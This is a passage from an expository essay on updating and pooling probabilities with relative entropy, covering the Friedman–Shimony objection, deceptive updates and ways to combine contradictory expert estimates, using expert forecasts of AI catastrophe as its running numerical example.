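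A forecaster might instead want a guarantee against doing badly. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happens, so higher is better. If outcome i happens, moving from the prior p to the tilted distribution q changes the score by log(qᵢ / pᵢ). As in the proof of the Pythagorean identity, the average change is the same under every distribution that meets the constraint. So if the true distribution meets it, the forecaster gains D(q, p) on average, which is 0.17 for the analyst matching 5%. No other choice guarantees as much, because if q is the true distribution, a forecaster who chose r gains only D(q, p) − D(q, r) on average. A forecaster who put everything on the 1% and 10% values would score minus infinity if the chance turned out to be 50%.

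The proof doesn't require repeated draws, but it assumes the expert is right. Moving a yes-or-no forecast from 3% to an expert's 5% raises the average score by about 0.006 if the true probability is 5%, but lowers it by about 0.016 if the true probability is 1%. The guarantee also covers only things that somebody can score. People will be able to check whether an AI catastrophe happened by 2100, but not whether its chance was 1% or 10%. On the yes-or-no question, every distribution with a mean of 5% gets the same score.

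Other scores also lead to other rules. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, so a forecaster who wants the same kind of guarantee under that score should minimise Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)². With equal prior weights, this gives the same answer as D†, and the forecaster would put 3.6% on the 50% value instead of 4.4%.

### What a Bayesian would have to expect

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised an objection that defenders of the method were still answering four decades later. It starts from the requirement that your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you might have after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely you think each piece of evidence is. If you expect to become less confident on average, you should be less confident already.

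Suppose the first analyst is about to read a survey and thinks it equally likely to report 5% or 25.6%. These average 15.3%, the analyst's own probability of catastrophe, so nothing seems wrong yet. But the weights don't balance:

| Chance of catastrophe | Weight now | If the survey reports 5% | If it reports 25.6% | Average afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 25% | 36.5% | 16.4% | 26.4% |
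| 1% | 25% | 35.1% | 16.7% | 25.9% |
| 10% | 25% | 24.0% | 20.2% | 22.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.4% | 46.7% | 25.6% |

The analyst gives the 10% value a weight of 25% today but expects to give it 22.1% tomorrow. Changing the two possible reports or adding more doesn't remove this mismatch. Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) proves that today's weights can never all equal the expected weights if the constrained quantity has three or more distinct values, unless the analyst is already certain that the report will equal the prior mean.

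The proof is short. The update multiplies the weight on each value f by exp(λf) / Z(λ). For the weights to balance, the average of this factor over all possible reports must be exactly 1 at every value of f in the prior. But unless λ is certain to be zero, the graph of this average against f bends upwards everywhere, so the average can equal 1 at no more than two values of f. Shimony states the result for equal prior weights, but the prior weights cancel out of the calculation, so the optimistic analyst with unequal weights has the same problem.

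A. Hobson, who defended Jaynes, thought this certainty was reasonable. Shimony replied with the example of a die about which we know only that it is a cube with the usual spots. Anyone certain that its long-run average will be 3.5 must also be certain that its centre of mass isn't in any of the many places that would favour one face over another. It's hard to see how someone who claims to know nothing else about the die could be sure of that. The equivalent for AI would be an analyst who spreads weight from 0.1% to 50% because they have little idea what the risk is, but is sure that the next survey will report 15.3%.

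Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, defended the method differently. They pointed out that learning that the expected value equals the prior mean leaves the distribution unchanged, and concluded that learning this is equivalent to learning nothing. Friedman disagrees, because the first is positive information about the expected value and the second is ignorance of it. He also thinks that treating the evidence as a range doesn't help. If the range includes the prior mean, the method changes nothing. Otherwise it moves the mean to the nearest edge, as if that edge had been the exact report, so the first analyst would respond to "between 2% and 10%" by adopting 10%.

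The objection does not apply when the constraint is the probability of an event. The constrained quantity then has only two values, 0 and 1, and the curve can pass through both. Someone who gives the event a 3% probability, and thinks an expert is equally likely to say 1% or 5%, will still be at 3% on average after hearing the expert.

### Deceptive updates

A defender can avoid Friedman and Shimony's objection by refusing to assign probabilities to what an expert might say, so Gaifman and Vasudevan look for a fault that doesn't depend on them. They call an updating method *deceptive*, for a given prior and kind of constraint, if there is an event whose probability falls whatever number the expert gives, unless that number leaves the prior unchanged.

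For example, a fair die has a prior probability of 2/3 of landing on 2, 3, 4 or 5. Minimising relative entropy to match any expected value other than 3.5 shifts weight towards 1 or 6 and lowers this probability. For an expected value of 4.5, it falls to 59.8%.

Gaifman and Vasudevan turn this into two bets. Someone who treats their probabilities as fair odds bets $1 on the four middle faces, to win $0.50. After hearing 4.5, they bet $0.50 against the same faces, to win $0.74. If a middle face comes up, the two bets cancel. If the die shows a 1 or a 6, the bettor loses $0.26. Other expected values change the size of the loss, but the bettor can never come out ahead, and could have known this before hearing the number. Gaifman and Vasudevan conclude that anyone who seriously considers that they might hear something other than 3.5 doesn't really have a confidence of 2/3 in the middle faces.

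Their results for expected values assume that the prior gives every outcome equal weight, and they depend on what the authors call a mean event. This is a group of outcomes whose average value equals the average over all the outcomes. The faces 2, 3, 4 and 5 are one, since they average 3.5. If there is no such group apart from the whole set, the update isn't deceptive. If there is one, and it also contains every outcome between its lowest and highest values, the update is deceptive. Some cases fall between these two conditions, and for them the question is still open. (For constraints on a conditional probability, as in the well-known Judy Benjamin problem, the update is always deceptive unless the conditioning event is certain.)

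The first analyst's four values pass this test because no smaller group of them averages 15.3%. An analyst who gave equal weight to 1%, 10% and 19% would fail it, because the mean is 10% and any report other than 10% reduces the weight on the 10% value. Changing 19% to 20% removes the mean event, so the method is no longer deceptive. But the weight on the 10% value can now rise from 33.33% to at most 33.36%, which is hardly any change in practice. Friedman and Shimony's objection applies to both sets of values, so it is a better guide to whether something is wrong.

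Gaifman and Vasudevan also describe a way to manipulate the method by relabelling the faces of the die from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 to 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3. Learning the expected label can then only raise the probability of the four faces that were originally in the middle. So before hearing any answer, a person could choose which way their belief will move by choosing which average to ask about. Gaifman and Vasudevan call a method that allows this *shifty*.

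### Conditioning on having heard the expert

Grünwald and Halpern also compare minimum relative entropy updating with the full Bayesian analysis they used to test Jeffrey's rule, which accounts for every message the source could have sent. For simplicity, they assume the source is accurate, meaning that the probabilities it reports are correct given that the message was received. For reports on two overlapping events, they find that minimum relative entropy almost always gives a different result from the full analysis.

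For example, the earlier prior over AI progress and catastrophe allows both rapid progress and catastrophe to happen, or neither. Suppose an expert says 5% for catastrophe and 50% for rapid progress. Matching only the 5% leaves rapid progress at 40.5%, and matching only the 50% leaves catastrophe at 3.3%, so matching one number doesn't produce the other. Grünwald and Halpern show that if the expert might have sent either of two such messages, and at least one of them has this property, then the minimum relative entropy update disagrees with the Bayesian analysis for at least one of the two. The exceptions are messages in which matching one number happens to produce the other, such as 5% and 40.5%. A pair of numbers picked at random from all possible pairs would have zero chance of being an exception.

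They don't think it is always practical to model every possible message. Doing so requires probabilities for things that someone might have said but didn't, and a person may not realise they need these until after hearing the report. As an alternative, they tentatively suggest ignoring the extra information, which they say does better than any of the standard rules in many situations.

### Expected values are not data

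Jaynes thought that Friedman and Shimony had asked an ill-defined question. In his view, a statement about an expected value describes a probability distribution. It isn't an event, so nobody can condition on it or give it a prior probability. Caticha defends a modern version of this view and distinguishes four situations:

- We know that an expected value is relevant to our question, and we know its number.
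- We know that it is relevant but not what the number is.
- We know the number but not whether it is relevant.
- We know neither.

We should ignore the quantity and keep a uniform distribution only in the last situation. In the second, which Caticha considers the most common in physics, we should use the tilted distribution with its multiplier unknown, and then estimate the multiplier from data. Caticha blames the Friedman–Shimony paradox on a misunderstanding of ignorance. Judging by the four situations, the mistake may be to assign a uniform distribution to someone who is waiting for a number they already consider relevant, as if they knew nothing.

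This reply removes the contradiction, but an analyst who plans to match a survey's number is in the second situation. Their real beliefs beforehand are therefore an average of tilted distributions, like the last column of the table above. The equal weights are then only a starting point for the calculation, and the method no longer updates what the analyst believed. Gaifman and Vasudevan reach a similar conclusion about Jaynes. On their reading, he used the method to choose a prior, never to update one, and only when the constraints captured all the physical influences at work in an experiment. For a die, he could point to the ivory missing from each spot, but nobody has a comparable list of influences for AI catastrophe.

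Caticha also warns against replacing expected values with sample averages, because a sample average is data and an expected value isn't. The two are close in large samples but can differ a lot in small ones. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* also rejects one of Jaynes's arguments for the usual way of turning data into constraints. Caticha's warning seems to apply to experts too. An expert's answer of "5%" on a survey is data about that expert, and the Bayesian way to use it is to ask how likely the expert was to give that answer under each possible value of the risk.

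Suppose the first analyst thinks the probability that an expert would say 5% is 0.05 if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, 0.20 if it is 1%, 0.30 if it is 10%, and 0.05 if it is 50%. Bayes' theorem then gives the four values weights of 8.3%, 33.3%, 50% and 8.3%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 15.3% to 9.5%, still well above the 5% that a moment constraint would impose.

An analyst could still choose to match 5% exactly. Gaifman and Vasudevan allow a constraint to represent the opinion of an expert someone defers to, much as we might take a doctor's word for the odds of a complication. The conservative attitude and the consistency axioms can then guide how the rest of the distribution should change, but the analyst needs other grounds for deciding whether the expert deserves that much trust.

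## What happens when the experts' probabilities contradict each other?

An analyst who trusts one expert completely can require the distribution to match that expert's probability exactly. But if one expert says 1% and another says 20%, no distribution can match both. A second-order distribution doesn't help, because its mean can't equal both numbers either.

A program may not report this failure clearly. With one multiplier for each expert, the function to maximise is

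L = 0.01λ₁ + 0.20λ₂ − log Z

Both constraints concern the same quantity, so Z depends only on the sum of the multipliers. If λ₁ = −t and λ₂ = t, then Z = 1 and L = 0.19t, which has no maximum. Newton's method fails at the first step because the covariance matrix has no inverse. Simple hill-climbing, which moves each multiplier in proportion to its own mismatch, is more misleading. The multipliers keep moving apart without limit, but the probability settles at 10.5%, where the two mismatches cancel. This is just the average of the two experts' probabilities, but someone who looked only at the probability would think the method had worked.

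### Averaging first

An analyst can also deliberately average the experts' probabilities and then impose the average as a single constraint. The linear pool gives 10.5%, so the updated probability of catastrophe is 10.5% for any prior that allows that value. Minimizing relative entropy then determines only how the probabilities of related events change. With the earlier prior, which gave catastrophe 3% and rapid AI progress 40%, imposing 10.5% raises the probability of rapid progress to 42.1%. Imposing the geometric pool's 4.8% raises it only to 40.5%.

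This repair is easy to explain, but the analyst has to choose the average before applying the method, and that choice affects the answer far more than any later step.

### Deriving the averages from relative entropy

Relative entropy can also produce the average itself. Instead of matching every expert, the analyst looks for the distribution with the least total relative entropy to the experts' own distributions. Each expert's distribution then plays the part that the prior played before. For a yes-or-no event and an expert who says pᵢ,

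D(q, pᵢ) = q log(q / pᵢ) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − pᵢ))

Give each expert a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to one, and minimise Σ wᵢ D(q, pᵢ). Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

log(q / (1 − q)) = Σ wᵢ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

The log odds of the combined probability, q, are the weighted average of the experts' log odds. This is the geometric pool. If two experts with equal weights give 1% and 20%, q is 4.8%.

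Relative entropy depends on direction, so the analyst could equally minimise Σ wᵢ D(pᵢ, q). The derivative is now zero when

Σ wᵢ pᵢ / q = Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − q)

The solution is q = Σ wᵢ pᵢ, the linear pool. Adamčík (2014), in *The Information Geometry of Bregman Divergences and Some Applications in Multi-Expert Reasoning*, proves both results for any number of outcomes. Each pool is best in its own direction:

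| Combined probability | Average D(q, pᵢ) | Average D(pᵢ, q) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.8% | 0.068 | 0.085 |
| 10.5% | 0.095 | 0.058 |

The first direction heavily penalises a candidate that gives probability to something an expert thought almost impossible. At 10.5%, the relative entropy is 0.157 to the 1% expert, compared with 0.033 to the 20% expert, so the combined probability falls below 10.5%.

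Minimum relative entropy updating always measures from the prior to the candidate, which by analogy favours the geometric pool. The analogy isn't very strong, because an expert's report is evidence and not the analyst's prior belief. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, give a separate justification for the other direction. Suppose each expert has watched a number of independent trials and reports how often the event occurred. The maximum likelihood estimate is then the linear pool, with weights proportional to the numbers of trials. If both experts had seen 100 trials, together they would have seen 21 events in 200 trials, and the pooled estimate would be 10.5%. If the expert with the lower estimate had seen 1,000 trials and the other 100, it would be 2.7%. For AI catastrophe the number of trials is zero, so this doesn't tell us much about which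 weights to use.

Hess and Levine also use the smallest achievable total as a measure of conflict. In the first direction, it is 0.135 for experts at 1% and 20%, and it would be zero if they agreed. They cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues, which implies that replacing both answers with 4.8% improves the experts' combined logarithmic score by 0.135 whether or not the catastrophe happens. The guarantee covers only the combined score, and if no catastrophe happens, the lower expert would have scored better by staying at 1%.

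The measure doesn't track ratios very closely. It is 0.19 for the two camps in the adversarial collaboration, whose probabilities are 0.12% and 20%, and 0.22 for two people who say 50% and 90%. The second pair therefore counts as the larger conflict, although their probabilities differ by a factor of less than two.

### Penalties instead of requirements

Neither derivation uses the analyst's prior. An analyst who wants to keep it can minimise the relative entropy to the prior plus a penalty for missing each expert's number. The penalty might be c(q − pᵢ)², or it might be c × D(q, pᵢ), where c says how much a miss matters. For a prior of 3% and experts at 1% and 20%, the answers are:

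| Penalty weight c on each expert | Squared penalty | Relative entropy penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 10.2% | 4.8% |

As the penalty weight grows, the answer approaches the linear pool under a squared penalty and the geometric pool under a relative entropy penalty. Unequal weights change the answer even more. With relative entropy penalties, a weight of 10 on the lower expert and 1 on the higher one gives 1.4%, and swapping the weights gives 13.8%. Using penalties guarantees a solution, but the analyst can adjust them to get almost any answer between the two experts' probabilities.

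Paaß (2013), in *MESA*, gives the weights a meaning by treating experts' probabilities as noisy measurements. Each probability counts as if it came from a sample, and a more reliable expert's sample is larger. If several distributions fit the probabilities equally well, the algorithm selects the one with the most entropy. This approach is sensible when someone can estimate the noise, for example by checking an expert's earlier answers to similar questions.

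Besson, Le Pennec and Allassonnière (2019), in *Learning from Both Experts and Data*, had used an entropy penalty to combine doctors' knowledge of rare diseases with patient data, and found the results sensitive to the size of the penalty. They replaced it with a method in which the amount of data determines how far the result moves away from the experts. That method can't be used for AI catastrophe. They also mention replacing an expert's exact number with an interval, but this resolves a contradiction only if the intervals overlap. An expert who accepts anything from 0.5% to 3% still contradicts one who accepts anything from 10% to 40%.

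### Pathways and their union

Experts can contradict each other even when they answer different questions. Suppose one expert gives a 2% chance of a catastrophe through deliberate misuse of AI, and another gives a 4% chance of one through loss of control. A third gives a 12% chance of a catastrophe through at least one of these pathways. The third number can't be right if the first two are, because the probability of at least one can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, which is 6%.

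Hess and Levine show how to find every condition of this kind. The coherent sets of answers form a convex shape with flat faces, and each face corresponds to one inequality. Here there are four: the probability of "at least one" can't be below that of misuse, below that of loss of control, above their sum, or above 100%. With more pathways and combinations, the list gets longer, and a person can easily violate a condition without noticing. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked undergraduates about simple and complex weather events. None gave coherent answers, although there were coherent answers close to theirs.

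*Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (Osherson and Vardi, 2006) addresses the same problem for a panel whose members may judge different but overlapping sets of events. Its coherent approximation principle selects the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from all the experts' numbers. The table compares it with Hess and Levine's version, which uses relative entropy in the direction that leads to the geometric pool.

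| Catastrophe through | Stated | Squared distance | Relative entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 2% | 4% | 2.9% |
| Loss of control | 4% | 6% | 5.7% |
| At least one of them | 12% | 10% | 8.6% |

Minimizing squared distance moves each number by two percentage points, which doubles the estimate for misuse. Minimizing relative entropy changes the odds of each event by the same factor, about 1.45, so small probabilities move by fewer points. Relative entropy seems more reasonable for rare events, since going from 2% to 4% is a much bigger change of opinion than going from 12% to 10%.

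Both corrections make the total probability exactly equal to the sum of the pathways' probabilities, which implies that no catastrophe involves both pathways, though none of the experts said that. The third expert may have been thinking of other pathways, such as an accident in which AI systems do what their operators want. In that case the three answers don't conflict, and the correction distorts all three. It is worth asking the experts what they meant before running any of these procedures.

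Another problem is that the answer depends on which questions people leave blank. In a blog post, *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Amira gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. Benito gives 20% and 60% to the first two, which leaves 20% for the third. If Benito states that last number, the coherent approximation principle gives the first outcome 25%. If he omits it, the principle gives 26.25%, although his opinion is the same. The result changes because the total distance then includes three terms for Amira but only two for Benito. Dividing each person's distance by their number of answers doesn't solve this, since the result is still 25.3% when Benito omits the number.

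Hess and Levine call the property missing here *content invariance*, which means that restating what someone's answers already imply should change nothing. It matters when some panel members answer for every pathway and others give only a total. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, examines four proposals for combining such answers and argues that none works.

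### Correcting and pooling

If the experts are individually incoherent, an analyst could correct each one and then pool the results, or pool the raw numbers and then correct the pool. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, works out when the order matters. In his example, Amira gives 50% to a flu pandemic in a particular year and 10% to no pandemic, and Benito gives 20% and 60%. Squared distance corrects them by adding the same amount to both of a person's numbers, so their probabilities of a pandemic become 70% and 30%. Relative entropy, in a form that allows for totals other than one, multiplies both numbers by the same factor and gives 83% and 25%. With equal weights on the two experts, the combined probability of a pandemic is:

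| Correction and pool | Correct first | Pool first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance, linear pool | 50% | 50% |
| Relative entropy, linear pool | 54.2% | 50% |
| Squared distance, geometric pool | 50% | 56.4% |
| Relative entropy, geometric pool | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Pettigrew proves that this pattern holds whenever the experts judge a complete list of exclusive outcomes. Within a large family of distance measures, squared distance is the only one that always gives the same answer with the linear pool whether the probabilities are corrected or pooled first. Relative entropy is the only one that does so with the geometric pool. With squared distance, correcting and pooling in a single step, as the coherent approximation principle does, also gives the same answer as either order.

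These results imply that an analyst who has chosen a pool for other reasons should also use the correction that goes with it. An analyst who averages the experts' probabilities linearly but corrects them by minimizing relative entropy will get a result that depends on an arbitrary choice of whether to pool or correct first. The results don't show which pool is better, and Pettigrew doesn't claim they do.

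### Experts who state only part of a distribution

Most experts give a few probabilities and leave the rest open. One method is to complete each expert's distribution separately, using maximum entropy, and then pool the completed distributions. Adamčík proves that no process of this kind can satisfy the *consistency principle*, which requires the result to match everything the experts said whenever possible.

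For example, suppose a catastrophe must have exactly one of three causes: misuse, loss of control or an accident. One expert says only that misuse has probability 1/3, and another says only that loss of control has probability 2/3. Maximum entropy completes the first distribution as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the second as (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Their geometric pool is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which matches neither expert's stated probability, although the experts could both be right.

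Wilmers (2015), in *A Foundational Approach to Generalising the Maximum Entropy Inference Process*, proposes the *social entropy process*, which considers everyone together. It selects a combined distribution v and, for each expert, a distribution wᵢ that agrees with what the expert said, so that the total of D(v, wᵢ) is as small as possible. If several combined distributions tie, it takes the one with the highest entropy. When every expert gives a complete distribution, the result is the geometric pool. (The *linear entropy operator*, which Adamcik and Wilmers (2013), in *Probabilistic Merging Operators*, study alongside it, reverses the direction and has the same relationship to the linear pool.)

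Wilmers proves that the social entropy process satisfies seven axioms. Three say that the order of the experts, the labels of the outcomes and the wording of equivalent statements make no difference. The others are:

- *Consistency*, as defined above.
- *Collegiality.* If the answer from some of the experts already agrees with what the rest said, adding the rest changes nothing. An expert who professes total ignorance therefore has no effect.
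- *Locality.* What the experts say about events outside a category doesn't affect the relative probabilities inside it.
- *Proportionality.* Replacing every expert with the same number of identical copies changes nothing.

Some of these axioms have odd consequences. In the example with three causes, consistency requires a probability of one third for misuse and two thirds for loss of control, which leaves zero for an accident, even though neither expert ruled one out. For AI risk, ruling out an accident seems worse than missing the experts' numbers by 8 and 17 percentage points.

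Locality rules out the linear pool. Suppose the expert who gives catastrophe a 1% probability thinks there is a two-thirds chance that misuse would be the cause, while the expert who gives it 20% thinks the chance is one third. If a catastrophe happens, the linear pool gives a 35% probability that misuse caused it. If the experts swap their probabilities of catastrophe but keep their views on its cause, this rises to 65%. The geometric pool gives 50% both times, as locality requires. But the linear pool's behaviour is defensible, because a catastrophe would be evidence that the expert who gave it 20% understood the situation better. It therefore makes sense to give that expert's view of the cause more weight.

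Under the social entropy process, information about one subject can also affect conclusions about an unrelated one, which violates an axiom that maximum entropy satisfies for a single person. In *The Irrelevant Information Principle for Collective Probabilistic Reasoning*, Adamčík and Wilmers give an example in which two experts assign 20% and 30% to an event, and the process combines these into 24.7%. When the same experts also disagree about a second, unrelated event, assigning it 20% and 40%, the combined probability of the first event falls to 24.5%.

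That change is tiny, but others can be much larger. Suppose the experts who give 1% and 20% for AI catastrophe also give 3% and 90%, respectively, for a particular candidate winning an election. The social entropy process then raises the probability of catastrophe from 4.8% to 7.9%. Neither expert said how the events are related, so the process can select distributions in which a catastrophe is much more likely if the candidate wins. The disagreement about the election then accounts for the disagreement about AI. This is absurd for an unrelated election, though it might be reasonable if the second question were about the speed of AI progress.

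Adamčík and Wilmers argue that a second disagreement may be evidence of how strongly the experts disagree in general. They also prove that the problem disappears if the additional statements are compatible and the original statements lead to a single answer without the tie-break. In their example of a chemical factory, two safety experts put the probability of a valve fault at 4% and 8%, and one of them also puts the probability of an electrical fault at 7%. The other has no view on the electrical fault, so the 7% estimate doesn't affect the combined probability of a valve fault, which is 5.7%.

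### What the repairs assume about reliability

An analyst who gives two experts equal weight still, in effect, favours one of them by choosing a pool. For experts at 1% and 20%, equal weights give 10.5% in the linear pool and 4.8% in the geometric pool. Getting 10.5% from the geometric pool would require giving the higher expert 76% of the weight, and getting 4.8% from the linear pool would require giving the lower expert 80%.

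The coherent approximation principle gives every answer the same weight, so someone who answers ten questions has more influence than someone who answers one. This makes sense only if people who answer more questions are more reliable. With penalties, the analyst has to state openly how reliable the experts are, which is an advantage as long as there is some basis for the numbers.

Wilmers imagines a chair who knows nothing about the experts' reliability or independence and takes their statements at face value. On this view, an expert who gives an event a probability of one in a trillion provides more information than one who says one half, and should have more influence. That holds only if such a low probability reflects real evidence. Wilmers accepts that the influence of near-zero answers is a practical problem and mentions setting a minimum probability, but regards this as ad hoc. If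 two experts say 0.01% and 20%, a minimum of 0.1% would more than triple the geometric pool, from 0.5% to 1.6%.

We can't tell from the contradiction which expert is more reliable, so we have to base the weights on other evidence. Superforecasters and AI experts were similarly accurate on near-term questions in the 2022 tournament, which is a modest reason to give the two groups similar weight. With equal weights, their medians for AI catastrophe by 2100 (2.13% and 12%) combine to 7.1% in the linear pool and 5.2% in the geometric pool.

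## How much does the answer depend on the prior and on the quantity constrained?

Even when there is only one expert, who says "5%", the analyst must decide which quantity should have that expected value. Jos Uffink examined this step in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996). Most presentations of the method start from a constraint, but people who apply it start from data, so they need a separate rule for turning data into constraints. The usual rule sets the expected value of a quantity equal to its observed average. Uffink points out that other rules are possible and lead to very different probabilities. He also thinks the choice of rule matters a great deal to the dispute over whether the method conflicts with Bayesian conditioning.

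*Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) compares three options for the same random sample: match its mean, match its median, or maximise entropy with no constraint. There are at least as many options for handling an expert's probability.

### Four ways to read "5%"

The two analysts from earlier consider chances of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The first gives the four chances equal prior weights, and the second, an optimist, puts most of the weight on 0.1%. The table shows the probability of catastrophe each analyst reaches, depending on what they take the expert's 5% to constrain.

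| Reading of the expert's 5% | First analyst | Optimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior, before the report | 15.3% | 1.7% |
| Mean of the odds | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Mean of the chance | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Median of the chance | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| Mean of the log odds | 18.7% | 15.0% |

The strangest result is in the log-odds row, where the first analyst started at 15.3%, heard a lower number and moved up. The prior gives its four values equal weights. Their mean, or linear pool, is 15.3%, but averaging their log odds, as a geometric pool does, gives only 3.2%. The expert's 5% lies between the two, so matching it lowers the mean chance if that is the quantity constrained, but raises the mean log odds if they are constrained instead. Matching the log odds changes the weights on the four values from 25% each to 19.1%, 22.6%, 26.9% and 31.5%. The mean chance depends mostly on the 50% value, which has gained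 weight, so the probability of catastrophe rises.

The median reading leaves the first analyst's prior unchanged, because half of the prior's weight already lies below 5% and half above. So we can't choose between the readings by asking which one changes the prior least, since that test would favor the median reading for the first analyst just because it changes nothing.

If the expert is stating the probability of the event and the analyst wants to adopt it, the right reading is the mean of the chance. But many published numbers don't quite fit that description. LEAP's 5% is the median of many people's probabilities. Someone who gives a best guess and a range for the risk may be reporting the middle of the range, not its mean. An analyst who pools a panel geometrically, and then requires the second-order distribution to reproduce the pooled log odds, has adopted the log-odds reading, perhaps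 without noticing.

Caticha raises the same problem for ordinary data. Anyone who knows a set of measurements also knows their squares and cubes, so we need a reason to constrain the average of one rather than another. Caticha says we have to settle this case by case. In physics, for example, thermal equilibrium singles out the energy of a system, not the square of the energy. Caticha allows one general exception, that the expected value of a quantity must be relevant to inferences about that same quantity. This supports constraining the chance of catastrophe when that is what we want to know, but it doesn't support constraining one quantity to learn about another.

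### Expected deaths

An analyst deciding how much to spend on AI safety might ask experts for the expected number of deaths instead of a probability. Suppose the analyst considers four outcomes: no deaths, 1 million, 1 billion, and 8 billion, which is roughly everyone. The prior probabilities are 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, so the prior mean is about 17 million deaths. An expert then gives an expected number of 100 million.

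The third column of the table shows the probabilities after updating to match the expert's mean. The two worst outcomes, which both count as an AI catastrophe, then have a total probability of 2.3%. The last column shows the probabilities that would result if the expert had given only this 2.3%, and not the expected deaths.

| Deaths | Prior | Mean of 100 million | 2.3% chance of AI catastrophe |
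| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| 1 million | 9% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 1 billion | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 8 billion | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Matching the mean multiplies the probability of extinction by eleven, although the expert never mentioned extinction. The probability of a billion deaths rises by only a third. Both updates give the same probability of AI catastrophe, but matching the mean makes extinction almost five times as likely as matching the direct estimate does.

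The probability of extinction rises by a larger factor than that of a billion deaths because the solution multiplies each prior probability by an exponential function of the number of deaths. The multiplier here is about 0.301 per billion deaths, so before rescaling, the billion-death outcome gets a factor of exp(0.301) ≈ 1.35 and extinction gets exp(8 × 0.301) ≈ 11.1, the eighth power of the first factor. Moving one percentage point of probability from no deaths to extinction adds 80 million expected deaths, while moving it to a billion deaths adds only 10 million. The analyst could also reach a mean of 100 million by leaving extinction at 0.1% and raising the billion-death outcome to 9.2%, but the relative entropy would be 0.134 instead of 0.017.

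A theorem in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) shows that fixing the expected value of one quantity determines the expected value of another only if the second is a constant plus a multiple of the first, at least over the outcomes that remain possible. If each death costs society a fixed amount, the expected number of deaths determines the expected cost. It doesn't determine the probability of extinction, which could be anything from zero to 1.25% if the mean is 100 million deaths. The method's answer of 1.1% is close to the top of that range. Grünwald suggests treating the solution as possibly wrong but useful for some predictions and not for others. Caticha similarly says that the expected energy of a gas is enough to find its temperature but not to locate a particular molecule.

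In this example, the prior probability of extinction has little effect on the answer. If the analyst had given extinction 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and moved the difference to no deaths, the update would still raise it to 1.05%. The tenfold difference nearly disappears because the multiplier grows until the expected deaths meet the constraint. Whether extinction is on the list of outcomes at all matters more. If it is left out, the update meets the constraint by raising the probability of the billion-death outcome to 10%.

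For this reason, an analyst who wants the probability of extinction should ask experts for it directly instead of deriving it from an estimate of expected deaths.

### Losses without a limit

At worst, the deaths example may have no solution if the constrained quantity can be arbitrarily large and the prior gives very large values enough probability.

Suppose an analyst is certain that a disaster will kill at least a million people, and assigns probability 1/x^1.5 to more than x million deaths. (This ignores, for now, that the world's population is finite.) The prior mean is 3 million deaths, and an expert gives a mean of 5 million. Raising the mean requires a positive multiplier λ, and exponential tilting then multiplies the prior density by exp(λx). The density falls in proportion to 1/x^2.5, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power of x. The tilted weights therefore add up to infinity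 however small λ is, and the analyst can't rescale them to a total of one.

The analyst can meet the target with almost no change to the prior. For example, moving one millionth of the probability to disasters that kill about 2 trillion people on average adds the required 2 million to the mean, and the relative entropy is at most 0.00002. Moving one billionth of the probability to disasters a thousand times larger makes it smaller still. The analyst can always lower the relative entropy further by moving less probability to larger disasters, so no distribution minimizes it.

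Lowering the mean causes no such problem, because a negative multiplier shrinks the tail. This analyst would have a solution if the expert said 2 million. With a Cauchy prior, which has heavy tails on both sides, the method fails whether the multiplier is positive or negative. Tallman and West use the Cauchy as an example of a prior with no solution when the constraint fixes the mean. They connect whether a solution exists to whether the prior has a moment generating function, which is Z(λ), the sum or integral that has to be finite.

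Deaths have a limit, so the analyst can cut the prior off at 8 billion. A solution then exists, but more than 80% of the extra expected deaths come from outcomes above 4 billion, whose probability rises from roughly 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. Financial losses have no obvious limit, and the choice of limit can largely determine the answer. Tallman and West note that quantities with upper and lower bounds avoid the non-existence problem. The probability that losses exceed a stated threshold is based on such a quantity, and it's also easier for an expert to judge than the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution.

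### Equal weights and how we divide the outcomes

If an analyst who doesn't know what prior to use gives every outcome equal weight, the result depends on what counts as one outcome.

If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, equal weights put the risk at 50%. Splitting catastrophe into misuse, loss of control and accident gives four outcomes and raises the risk to 75%. If the three causes can also occur together, there are eight combinations, seven of which include at least one cause, so the risk is 87.5%. Halpern and Koller get the same result with colours in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. With no information about an object, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that it is colourful, but 7/8 if we define "colourful" as red, blue or green and treat these as separate yes-or-no properties.

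Nobody would seriously put the risk of AI catastrophe at 87.5% on this basis, but the same problem can be harder to notice with a second-order distribution, which spreads weight over possible values of the risk. Suppose the analyst thinks the chance lies between 0.1% and 50% and spreads the weight evenly. If "evenly" means equal weight per percentage point, the probability of catastrophe is 25%. If it means equal weight per unit of log odds, the probability is 10%. Constraining the mean to an expert's 5% brings both probabilities to 5%, but the distributions still differ. The first puts about 17% of its weight on chances of 1% or less, and the second puts about 45% there.

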